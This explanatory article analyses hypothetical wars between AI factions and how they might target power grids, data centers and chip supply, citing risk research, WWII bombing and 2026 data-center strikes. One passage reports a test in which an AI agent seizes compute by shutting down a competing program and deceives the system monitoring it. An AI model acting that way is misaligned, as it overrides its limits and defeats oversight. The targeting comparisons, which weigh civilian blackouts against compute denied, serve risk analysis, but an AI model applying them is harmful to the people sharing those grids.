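# Targeting of power grids, data centers and supply chains in conflicts between AI systems

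## What AI systems run on and what a conflict between them means

Some researchers who study AI risk have asked what would happen if powerful AI systems fought one another. Each side would need compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and would have a reason to deprive its rivals of it. People also depend on the electricity, water, cables and factories that compute requires. If two sides cut off each other's power, they could also black out homes, hospitals and waterworks on the same network and disable telephones, without aiming at any of them. In a draft paper on how many superintelligent systems to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs.

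No war between AI systems has taken place. The combatants would be AI factions, each made up of one or more AI systems acting together toward goals that conflict with those of other AI systems. A faction might be a single system, thousands of copies of one model, or an alliance of different models.

### From the chip factory to the running model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and it works only while processors carry out calculations with them. The file is easy to copy, so the model can survive the loss of one data center. Computing power is much harder to replace, so AI factions in conflict would plausibly fight over it.

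The compute for advanced AI comes from leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. Machines in chip factories build circuits onto discs of silicon, layer by layer. Other plants connect the chips to memory and build them into servers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how nations compete over AI, puts eight accelerators (chips that do many calculations in parallel) in a server and four servers in a cabinet, so a cabinet about seven feet tall holds 32 accelerators. A data center holds rows of these cabinets.

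Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Clancy and Naugle give a range of 30 to 100 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers, with some as high as 250. A 100-kilowatt rack uses as much power as several dozen electric kettles running continuously. Above roughly 100 kilowatts, air cannot cool the chips and liquid has to carry the heat away, so pumps, pipes and often a water supply must also keep working. Network cables let thousands of chips share one training run, and other cables bring in users' requests. Chips, pumps and power supplies also wear out, and for now people have to stock and fit the spares. *AI Sovereignty* treats skilled staff as a separate limit, since a country can train more of them only slowly and at high cost. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly lists energy and telecommunications networks, supply chains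 and technical labor alongside the chips and buildings.

Many of the things a data center needs lie outside it. These upstream targets include power lines, fuel supplies and chip factories, and the effects of losing them appear at very different speeds. Without new chips, existing servers keep running, but over months and years capacity stops growing and failed parts go unreplaced. Without grid electricity, a data center runs only as long as its batteries and backup generators last. A surplus of one input cannot make up for a lack of another. Clancy and Naugle describe how a country with many accelerators can stall because it lacks the power or water to use them, and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes the same point about two economies that have adopted AI equally but whose grids are not equally reliable.

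### How a power grid works

Electricity is the input that data centers most obviously share with everyone else. Power stations, wind farms and solar farms generate it, and a transformer near the plant raises the voltage, often to several hundred thousand volts, so that less energy is lost as heat over long distances. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the loss falls to about a hundredth.

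High-voltage transmission lines carry power over long distances to substations, where switches route it and isolate faults, and transformers lower the voltage. Local distribution lines then run to streets and buildings, where smaller transformers reduce the voltage again to the 120 or 230 volts of a household socket. Very large customers, including big data centers, may connect directly to the high-voltage network. The biggest transformers, called large power transformers, change the voltage of bulk electricity. Manufacturers build them to order, and a utility that loses one may wait a long time for another.

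A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. On most grids, a mismatch changes the frequency at which the current alternates, which is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops. Operators keep some plants in reserve for this. If the reserve runs out, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Generators and lines also have protective switches that take them out of service before they are damaged. Each disconnection changes the load on the remaining equipment and sometimes overloads it, so a fault in one place can black out a region that was not itself attacked. The sudden loss of a very large customer also disturbs the balance, because supply then exceeds demand and the frequency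 rises.

Many power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators restart a grid after a blackout by first using the few stations that can start alone. They then reconnect other stations and neighborhoods in small steps, keeping supply and demand equal throughout. This usually takes hours or days unless equipment is damaged, in which case the time depends on how long the repairs take.

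Water utilities need electricity to pump and treat water, and mobile phone masts stop working without it once their batteries run down. Most of the human harm in an AI conflict could therefore be indirect, caused by the loss of a service rather than by blast or fire at the target.

### What the scenario assumes

The scenario requires several AI systems that have conflicting goals, can cause physical damage, and are not under effective human control. People who study AI risk dispute each of these conditions.

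Start with "several". If the first very powerful system could eliminate its rivals at once, there would be no war worth the name. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put this into a simple model. Let AT be the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, DT the time the second system needs to prepare a defense, and LT the lag between them. The leader wins outright if

AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 20. If the second system is 15 days behind, the leader wins, because its attack is ready on day 30 and the second system's defense is not ready until day 35. If the second system is only 5 days behind, its defense is ready on day 25 and both survive. In one illustration of the model, the lag is probably months while attack and defense take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. Those inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.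 Still, under this model a lasting war requires rivals of similar age or defenses that are quick to build. The model's main weakness for the present subject is that it allows only a single round, in which every attack either succeeds completely or fails. It therefore cannot represent a long exchange of partial attacks on power and supplies, which would hurt people most.

Conflicting goals do not have to end in violence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model, a standard theory of why states fight. Suppose two factions dispute 100 data centers. Each has an even chance of winning them all, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. War comes when the sides disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.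 If one faction rates its chances at 80 percent, it will insist on at least 70, but a rival that still expects an even fight will give up no more than 60, so no split is acceptable to both.

The factions would weigh human losses only if one of them cares about those losses or depends on the people who suffer them. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) separates the question of whether capable AIs would avoid conflict that damages their own interests from the question of whether conflict that harms people would damage those interests at all. This distinction weakens the hope that intelligent systems would simply negotiate, because they might negotiate very well and still agree to limits that protect servers but not cities.

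Physical damage could come through machines that an AI system controls or through people whom it pays, deceives or commands. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes one route: a country in a long war has reasons to put imperfectly aligned AI into command, logistics and intelligence, because delay hurts its war effort. The paper also notes that fear of a failure in battle could instead make armies more cautious. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes AI rivalry on a much smaller scale. In its test, an AI agent that is short of memory on a shared computer may shut down a competing program and give a deceptive justification to the system monitoring the agent. The competing program is an ordinary script, so the test concerns grabbing compute and provides little evidence about war.

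If people could call the systems off, the conflict would either stop or become a war between the people in charge. The boundary between such a war and a conflict between AI systems is blurry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which states hand their armies to automated systems with fixed rules for retaliation, and the machines go on fighting as the humans die out.

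People might not recognize a war between AI systems. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody argues that it would be silent and over almost at once, leaving researchers puzzled by an AI system that had inexplicably failed. But the essay also lists infrastructure failures among the possible signs, and people would notice those, though they might well blame someone else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises run for RAND, an American research organization. Participants facing a global cyberattack wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

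### A thin literature and borrowed evidence

Most writing on AI conflict does not cover conflict between AI systems. RAND's exercises and Goldstein's paper examine conflict between AI and humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) and Clancy and Naugle's work examine conflict between states, a literature that extends to plans for sabotaging rival AI projects. Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-driven extinction into five routes, none of which is a war between AI factions. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 documents that classify AI risks and found that only 7 percent of the frameworks covered risks from interacting AI systems, a category that includes accidents and collusion as well as conflict.

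Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call AIs with conflicting goals "very important to study" and observe that most safety research has dealt with a single rogue system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They define conflict broadly as any outcome, in a situation where interests partly overlap, that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as war. They mention that one AI system might coerce another by limiting its resources, but they deliberately keep to examples of modest scale and do not extend the idea to power stations.

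Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the possibility of lasting war between superintelligences, but still tentatively prefer a world with several of them rather than one. They reason that if one system in ten shared human values, a large population would contain some allies, whereas a single winner would have only a one-in-ten chance of being an ally. They grant that frequent, persistent conflict could change their preference. They leave open how bad such conflict would be for bystanders, so evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

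Wars between states show how the sustained destruction of power plants affects people, and Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026 show that computing is already a target. These cases are less useful for predicting what an AI faction would choose to hit, because human leaders have cities of their own to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and that restraint in war often depends on each side having the same things to protect. He is writing about AI against humanity, but his point applies in part to conflicts between AIs. Two factions might agree to spare each other's data centers but have no similar reason to spare a town.

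Accidental outages are better documented than attacks, and a water pump without electricity stops whether a storm or an enemy cut the line. But estimates based on accidents will tend to be too low for a deliberate campaign, because nobody is trying to prolong an accidental outage and neighboring regions can usually send crews and equipment. Storms and heat waves can also make the estimates too high, because the weather that brings down the lines kills people directly.

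That leaves reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, supported by a few experiments. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapse only 54 percent of the time. In another study, all five models tested showed some escalation when they played the leaders of eight simulated nations. Both studies date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, in games where no physical equipment was at stake. They give some reason to doubt that AI systems will cooperate by default, but they cannot be used to estimate whether a faction would cut a power line, or which one.

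## Choosing targets: computers, power or supplies

A faction that wanted to deny a rival compute could destroy the rival's chips or cut off something they need. The harm to the rival depends on how much computing stops and for how long. On some plausible numbers, cutting the power supply would hurt the rival most, even when a city depends on the same supply.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

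Express each of a data center's inputs as the share of the full workload that it could support, and the site runs at the lowest share:

usable compute = min(chips, electricity, cooling, network, staff).

If a site has enough chips for its full workload but enough electricity for only 80 percent of it, an attacker gains nothing at first by destroying a tenth of the chips, because the site still has more chips than it can power. Removing a tenth of the electricity cuts the site to 72 percent of its workload.

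Duration matters as much as size, so a rough measure of the damage is

computing lost = share of capacity disabled × time to restore it.

The table applies the formula to one large site that shares its power supply with 500,000 people, using invented numbers. A site-month is the work that one site does in a month at full capacity, and a person-month is one person without electricity for a month.

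| Strike | Share disabled | Time to restore | Computing lost | Public loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips | 10% | 12 months | 1.2 site-months | None |
| All power, briefly | 100% | Two weeks | About 0.5 site-months | About 230,000 person-months |
| All power, for longer | 100% | Three months | 3 site-months | 1.5 million person-months |

The power cut does more damage than the loss of chips only if it lasts longer than 1.2 months, or about five weeks. The three-month figure assumes that the power stays off completely until the last day. If engineers restored it steadily over the three months, the site would lose about 1.5 site-months, not much more than in the chip strike. The site would lose 6 site-months if an attack left it without half its chips for a year. Attacking the power supply therefore looks best when repairs would take months and the attacker cannot thoroughly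 damage the data center itself.

The long power cut would deprive the rival of two and a half times as much computing as the chip strike, so a faction that gave no weight to the 500,000 people would prefer it. If the faction gave them some weight, it would have to decide whether the extra 1.8 site-months of lost computing justified 1.5 million person-months without electricity.

The public's share of the loss could be smaller than the table suggests. Half a million Americans live in roughly 200,000 homes, which together use about 240 megawatts on average, while a very large AI site may draw 1,000. A utility that recovered a quarter of the lost supply could reconnect every home and leave the data center off. That depends on people still deciding who gets power first, because a faction that controlled the grid might power its own servers before the homes.

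Clancy and Naugle describe states facing a similar choice. In their model, each country tries to expand its own inputs while choosing which of its rival's inputs to degrade. The model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to rank the options.

### Comparing the possible targets

Besides repair time, an attacker would weigh how much computing depends on one place, how easily the owner can defend it, how long stockpiles would soften the loss, and how much the attack would hurt the attacker.

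| Target | Concentration | Time to restore | Defense | Stocks | Harm to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Large sites, but a rival may have many | Months to years after severe damage | Owners can concentrate defenses, but the sites are big | Spare chips and idle capacity elsewhere | Loses chips it might have captured |
| Public electricity | Several data centers may share one supply | Hours to more than a year | Difficult across a whole region | Batteries and generator fuel, usually for hours or days | High if it uses the same grid |
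| Fuel | Varies by region and fuel | Days to months | Difficult along long routes | Stored fuel, for days to months | High if it buys from the same suppliers |
| Chip factories | Very few for leading-edge chips | Years | Few sites to protect | Installed chips keep working | Loses its own future supply |

Every target has drawbacks. Closing a chip factory would have the longest-lasting effect, but a faction that expected the war to last only weeks would gain almost nothing from it. A power cut works quickly but may also stop the attacker's own servers, especially if both sides rent space in the same region.

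An attacker that wants to capture its rival's chips, as in the earlier example of two factions disputing 100 data centers, has a reason to keep them intact. Cutting the power would stop the rival from using the chips without destroying them. The attacker's interest in preserving the hardware would therefore give it a reason to target a power supply that people also use.

### The case for striking data centers directly

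In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay from October 2026, Connor Martin points out that data centers are very large, cannot move, and take a lot of money and labor to rebuild. Replacing the chips can be even harder. Ukrainian drones hit sites housing supercomputers owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company, and Russia cannot easily buy more of the American-designed chips they used. For an owner in that position, the 12 months in the table could become several years.

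Power plants built at the data center make an upstream strike less effective. Suppose the site in the example could make 80 percent of its own electricity. A three-month failure of the public supply would then reduce its output by only 0.6 site-months, half as much as losing a tenth of its chips would. The attacker would have to hit the site's own power plant, and that might harm the surrounding population much less than cutting the public supply.

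Dispersal has a similar effect. Ten equal data centers might each run at 90 percent of capacity on a separate grid. If one loses power, the other nine have just enough spare capacity between them to take over its work. Something like this already happens with ordinary cloud services. Martin quotes Amazon's statement that most customers of its damaged Gulf data centers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

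But rerouting work to other sites protects against a direct strike just as well as against a power cut, so it lowers the value of both. It works well for answering users' requests, which can move to whichever site has room. It works less well for a large training run, which normally needs its chips close together. A tenth of the capacity at each of nine distant sites is a poor substitute for one whole site, unless the developer has learned to spread training over long distances. A rival is most exposed to an upstream attack if it keeps its training in one region, on one grid and with little power of its own.

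### Bottlenecks in the German war economy

Military planners have faced this choice before. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama, where American air officers trained, developed what historians call industrial web theory. They reasoned that because the industries of a modern economy depend on one another, bombers could stop the whole economy by destroying a few well-chosen points. In one of their examples, a flood at a factory that made a special spring for aircraft propellers held up aircraft production far away. When American officers drew up a plan for the air war against Germany in 1941, they put electric power first among the economic systems to bomb.

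The ball-bearing raids were the clearest test of the theory. Nearly every moving machine needs bearings, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The US government had set up the Survey to assess the bombing's results. The Survey found that a raid in August 1943 cut Schweinfurt's output to 35 percent of its previous level by September, but it found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production.

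German factories had stocks of bearings to draw on, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. The machines inside the plants had also survived much better than the buildings. Most importantly, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months, which gave the Germans time to disperse production. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later maintained that persistent attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill. He was guessing about a campaign that never took place, but his view is consistent with the fact that disabling a large share of capacity for a short time may reduce output only slightly, particularly when a stockpile covers the gap.

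In the oil campaign of 1944, Allied bombers attacked Germany's fuel plants repeatedly. Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a limited number of synthetic plants, and it had little to spare. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported that these plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September. Repairs were often fast. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers restored partial production about ten days after the first raid. But bombers attacked the plant 22 times in all, and it averaged only 9 percent of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. The time to restore an input therefore depends on how often the attacker returns as well as on how long one repair takes. People who share a power supply with a target could be without power for far longer than an estimate based on one repair would suggest.

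Electricity was first on the target list in 1941, but the Allies largely left it alone, partly because they believed German operators could make up for losses in one area by sending power from another. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that this belief was wrong. The German grid was already short of capacity, and German officials had worried during the war that the Allies would find out. The Survey judged that early, sustained attacks on the power system would have seriously affected war production.

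This only indirectly supports attacking electricity. The judgment rests on captured records and interviews with German officials, because there was no sustained campaign against the German grid to study. It also concerns factories, so we can learn little from it about what months without power would have done to civilians.

Still, an AI faction could make mistakes similar to the planners'. They overestimated the effect of losing bearings and underestimated the effect of losing electricity because they misjudged the enemy's stocks and substitutes. A capable AI faction might have much better information, but its rival would have every reason to hide shortages and exaggerate reserves. An attacker that could not tell which input was scarcest might strike several, which would harm bystanders more than the model of a single well-chosen target implies.

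### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threatening a rival's computing is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*. It concerns states, chiefly the United States and China, whose leaders want to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state came close to an AI monopoly, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage its project first. If every state expects this, none should attempt a monopoly.

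"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses to a rival's AI project as a ladder. The lowest rungs are espionage and covert sabotage of training, followed by open cyberattacks, which could reach nearby power plants as well as the data center. Physical attacks on data centers are higher up, and the top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. A cyberattack on a power plant is therefore on a lower rung than a missile strike on a data center, even though the plant may serve far more people.

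Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not put a city in the crossfire. Distance would protect residents from blast and fire, but much less from power cuts, because a city hundreds of miles from a data center may share its transmission network and lose power with it.

**Red lines.** Deterrence usually needs a line that the other side can recognize, and critics doubt that AI development offers one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic AI risk, warns that a developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and usually traceable to the country responsible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence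 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centers are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can produce a jump in ability without a matching jump in hardware. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or take a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud services as evidence of one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US grid that way. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose drawing a fairly definite line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to act. MIRI thinks it could happen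 too fast for that. This disagreement about speed matters more than the line's precision, because even a clear line is useless if a rival crosses it and wins before anyone can respond.

AI factions already at war would not need an agreed red line before attacking, but they would still have to find each other's computing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine a state that fires missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced system there. Warring factions could make the same error more easily, because their models could run on rented servers alongside bank or hospital records.

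**Delay and dispersal.** The second dispute is over whether sabotage could stop a project or only delay it. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model after someone interferes with training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the two war games the essay mentions, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He believes neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any success to be temporary because more efficient algorithms and distributed training will eventually reduce the need for giant data centers.

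Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's best systems still require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. This reply is fairly strong for now, but it may stop holding as the technology changes. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the conditions are narrow, because security at AI projects must be good enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work.

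Dispersing data centers could also make their power and chip supplies more tempting targets. An attacker might have to strike hundreds of data centers one by one, whereas one regional grid may supply many of them, and a handful of factories supply chips to nearly all. Whether an attack on a grid gained anything would depend on whether the data centers were on different grids, since a blackout could affect every site on a shared one.

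If attacks on AI projects only cause delay, a state that badly wants to stop its rival may escalate by threatening something else. MIRI calls this a shift from denial (making the project fail) to punishment (making success too painful), which could include attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say better security could also lead to escalation, by making cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless and leaving missiles as the only credible threat. Wildeford and Delaney warn that even a cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, since in 2018 the US government reserved that option for sufficiently damaging attacks. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side prepares to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

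Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder with inspections and regular talks would at least make it more predictable. This is a reasonable defense of having rules, but it assumes that governments will follow them under extreme pressure. It is less reassuring about AI factions, which might have no diplomats, treaties or public demanding that they stop.

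Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection would look to rivals like preparation for a bid for dominance and leave them fewer ways to respond short of war.

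How a data center is protected affects the people who live near it. Stronger walls and air defenses around the chips could lead an attacker to target the local power supply instead. Spare capacity and faster repairs on the public grid would make that supply a less rewarding target and would also help keep homes supplied with power.

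## Attacks on data centers in war

In 2026, countries at war bombed each other's data centers, first in the Gulf and Iran and later in Ukraine and Russia. These attacks are the nearest real cases to one AI faction denying compute to another. The comparison is loose because people picked the targets, and many of the buildings ran banking and taxi apps alongside or instead of AI. The table lists the best-documented cases.

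| Target and date | Attacker's stated reason | Computing lost | Civilian services lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE, from March 1 | Support for US forces | Two of three zones | Bank apps, payments, taxis | Unfinished in mid-September, with some data gone for good |
| Amazon, Bahrain, from early March | Support for US forces | One zone, then the whole region | Online services of Amazon's customers | Next update due in early 2027 |
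| Bank Sepah, Tehran, March 11 | Unknown | One computing center | Online banking | Unknown |
| Sharif University, Tehran, April 6 | None given | Computing center and servers | University websites, services to companies | Unknown |
| Yandex, Russia, October 7–11 | Response to Russian strikes | One site and parts of others | Taxis, food delivery, cloud services | Most services in about a month, equipment in up to six |
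| Sberbank, Russia, October 14 | Response to Russian strikes | None, according to the bank | None, according to the bank | Not needed, on the bank's account |

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. The next afternoon, "objects" hit a data center in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and started a fire, according to a company notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A second AWS site in the UAE and one in Bahrain went down within about a day. Amazon then confirmed, in a statement carried by the tech news site The Stack, that drones had directly struck two of its UAE buildings. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power inside, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

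Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem reported outages after the strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centers supported US military and intelligence networks. The US military uses Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in part to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that nobody knew whether the strikes had affected any military computing. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests that Iran may also have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and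 make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site in March. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate, but Amazon said only that a drone had struck close by. RUSI attributes the damage to debris. A drone that missed its target would fit both Fars's claim and Amazon's.

There is less doubt about Iran's intentions in the later attacks. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), an outage log from Kong, a software company that used AWS in Bahrain, records reduced service on March 23 and a major outage by April 2. In July the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed an AWS site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in response to US bombing of an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant. OODAloop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* describes images that show damage at two Bahrain sites, but not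 how severe it was. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026), the July attack apparently had no effect on Amazon's services because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere.

Repairs have been slow. On September 15, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, also reports that Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

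### Why the backups failed

Cloud companies plan for equipment failures. AWS divides its service into regions, such as the UAE, and each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them. A fire or a local power failure should disable only one zone, and the others should take over its work.

Suppose three equal zones share 200 units of work and each can handle 100. If one zone fails, the other two can do all the work, but if two fail, the last can do only half, and in practice may do less.

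Two zones should very rarely go down at once if their failures are unrelated. If each zone were down on one day in 100, at random, two or more would be down together on about one day every nine years. But an attacker who hits one zone has good reason to hit another on the same day. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two UAE zones at once broke the standard recovery plans, which relied on one zone backing up another.

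The UAE's third zone kept running in March, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two zones, according to a copy of Amazon's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Databases can create this kind of dependence. Many keep three copies of each record and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it, which prevents conflicting versions. With one copy in each zone, such a database can survive the loss of any single zone, but if it loses two, it has to stop accepting changes even though the third copy is intact.

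A copy in another country would have survived, but AWS leaves customers to arrange their own remote backups, and the law can forbid storing data abroad. Abuwasel notes that many governments require sensitive public-sector data to stay inside their borders, and that firms bidding for government contracts often must follow the same rule. A company that obeys it may keep its main copy and its backup within reach of the same attacker.

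The Gulf customers who moved their work to other regions could do so because the rest of Amazon's network was undamaged. If a war between AI factions damaged data centers in many regions at once, there might not be enough spare servers for everyone, and a faction that controlled the remaining servers could put its own work first.

An attack on a data center might cause more permanent losses for bystanders than for the AI faction it targets. The faction would probably prepare better than the businesses that share its servers, by copying its models to other countries in advance. A small company with a single copy of its accounts could lose them for good.

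### Computing centers in Tehran

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, cites reports that US and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

On March 11 a missile destroyed a computing center of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of Iran's military. The bank was processing military salaries at the time, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*, and The Jerusalem Post expected the damage to interrupt those payments for a while. Customers could not bank online, though their cards still worked. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank the day before, so the missile cannot have caused all of these problems.

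After an attack on a bank's data center in Iran, Iran threatened banks with US and Israeli ties across the region. w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) reported that Citigroup and Standard Chartered began evacuating their Dubai offices.

The airstrike on Sharif University of Technology on April 6 came closer to an attack on AI. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. According to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*, the university's president told reporters that Sharif had been training AI models in Persian for two years and provided services to hundreds of companies. *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026) reported that a student who worked at the AI center said most of its equipment was gone.

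The president believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from developing AI. That is possible, but the United States and Israel gave no official reason, and there are other explanations. Several countries had sanctioned Sharif over alleged work for Iran's military and its missile program, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). The strike also took down all the university's web services after the war had forced classes online.

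### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Russia struck data centers in Ukraine in September. Ukraine describes its October attacks on Yandex and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, as a response to Russian strikes on its data sites, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The choice of targets suggests that Ukraine also aimed to hinder Russia's AI development, because the two companies are the country's leading AI developers.

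Drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo on the night of October 7, in Kaluga the next night and in Vladimir on the night of October 10. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that the Sasovo site had stopped work completely and that nobody was hurt. Yandex said the Kaluga strike had disabled several sections of the building. The company's taxi and food delivery businesses reported disruptions.

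On October 14, drones hit Sberbank's data center in Balakovo, the largest in Russia. The bank said all its services were running normally. Some Russian commentators concluded that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex does. There may also have been less AI hardware to damage, since the supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not due to start operating until 2027.

The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). That figure overstates the damage, because Kaluga lost only part of its equipment. The newspaper cites an estimate that full repairs could take up to six months. If the entire 11 percent had stayed offline for that long, Russia would have lost about three weeks of its total data center output. The real loss was almost certainly smaller,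 since most services were back by mid-November.

On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes and that the rest was permanently lost. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the loss at 2.84 percent and notes that the company later changed its default backup settings.

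Accounts conflict on whether Ukrainian strikes damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. Four computing specialists interviewed by the Russian science outlet T-invariant were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. According to the resulting article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), cleaning away soot could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years. On October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them and was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

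Neither account is fully reliable. The specialists were judging from outside the company. Yandex could examine its machines, but it had customers to reassure and good reason not to tell Ukraine if the strikes had worked. The headline on Udinmwen's November 14 article still called the supercomputers damaged, but nobody appears to have published an independent inspection.

Even if Yandex's account is true, the company had not brought the machines back online by October 26, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) shows. The strikes therefore put all three out of use for at least two weeks, and possibly for years if the specialists were right.

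### Did the strikes set back anyone's AI?

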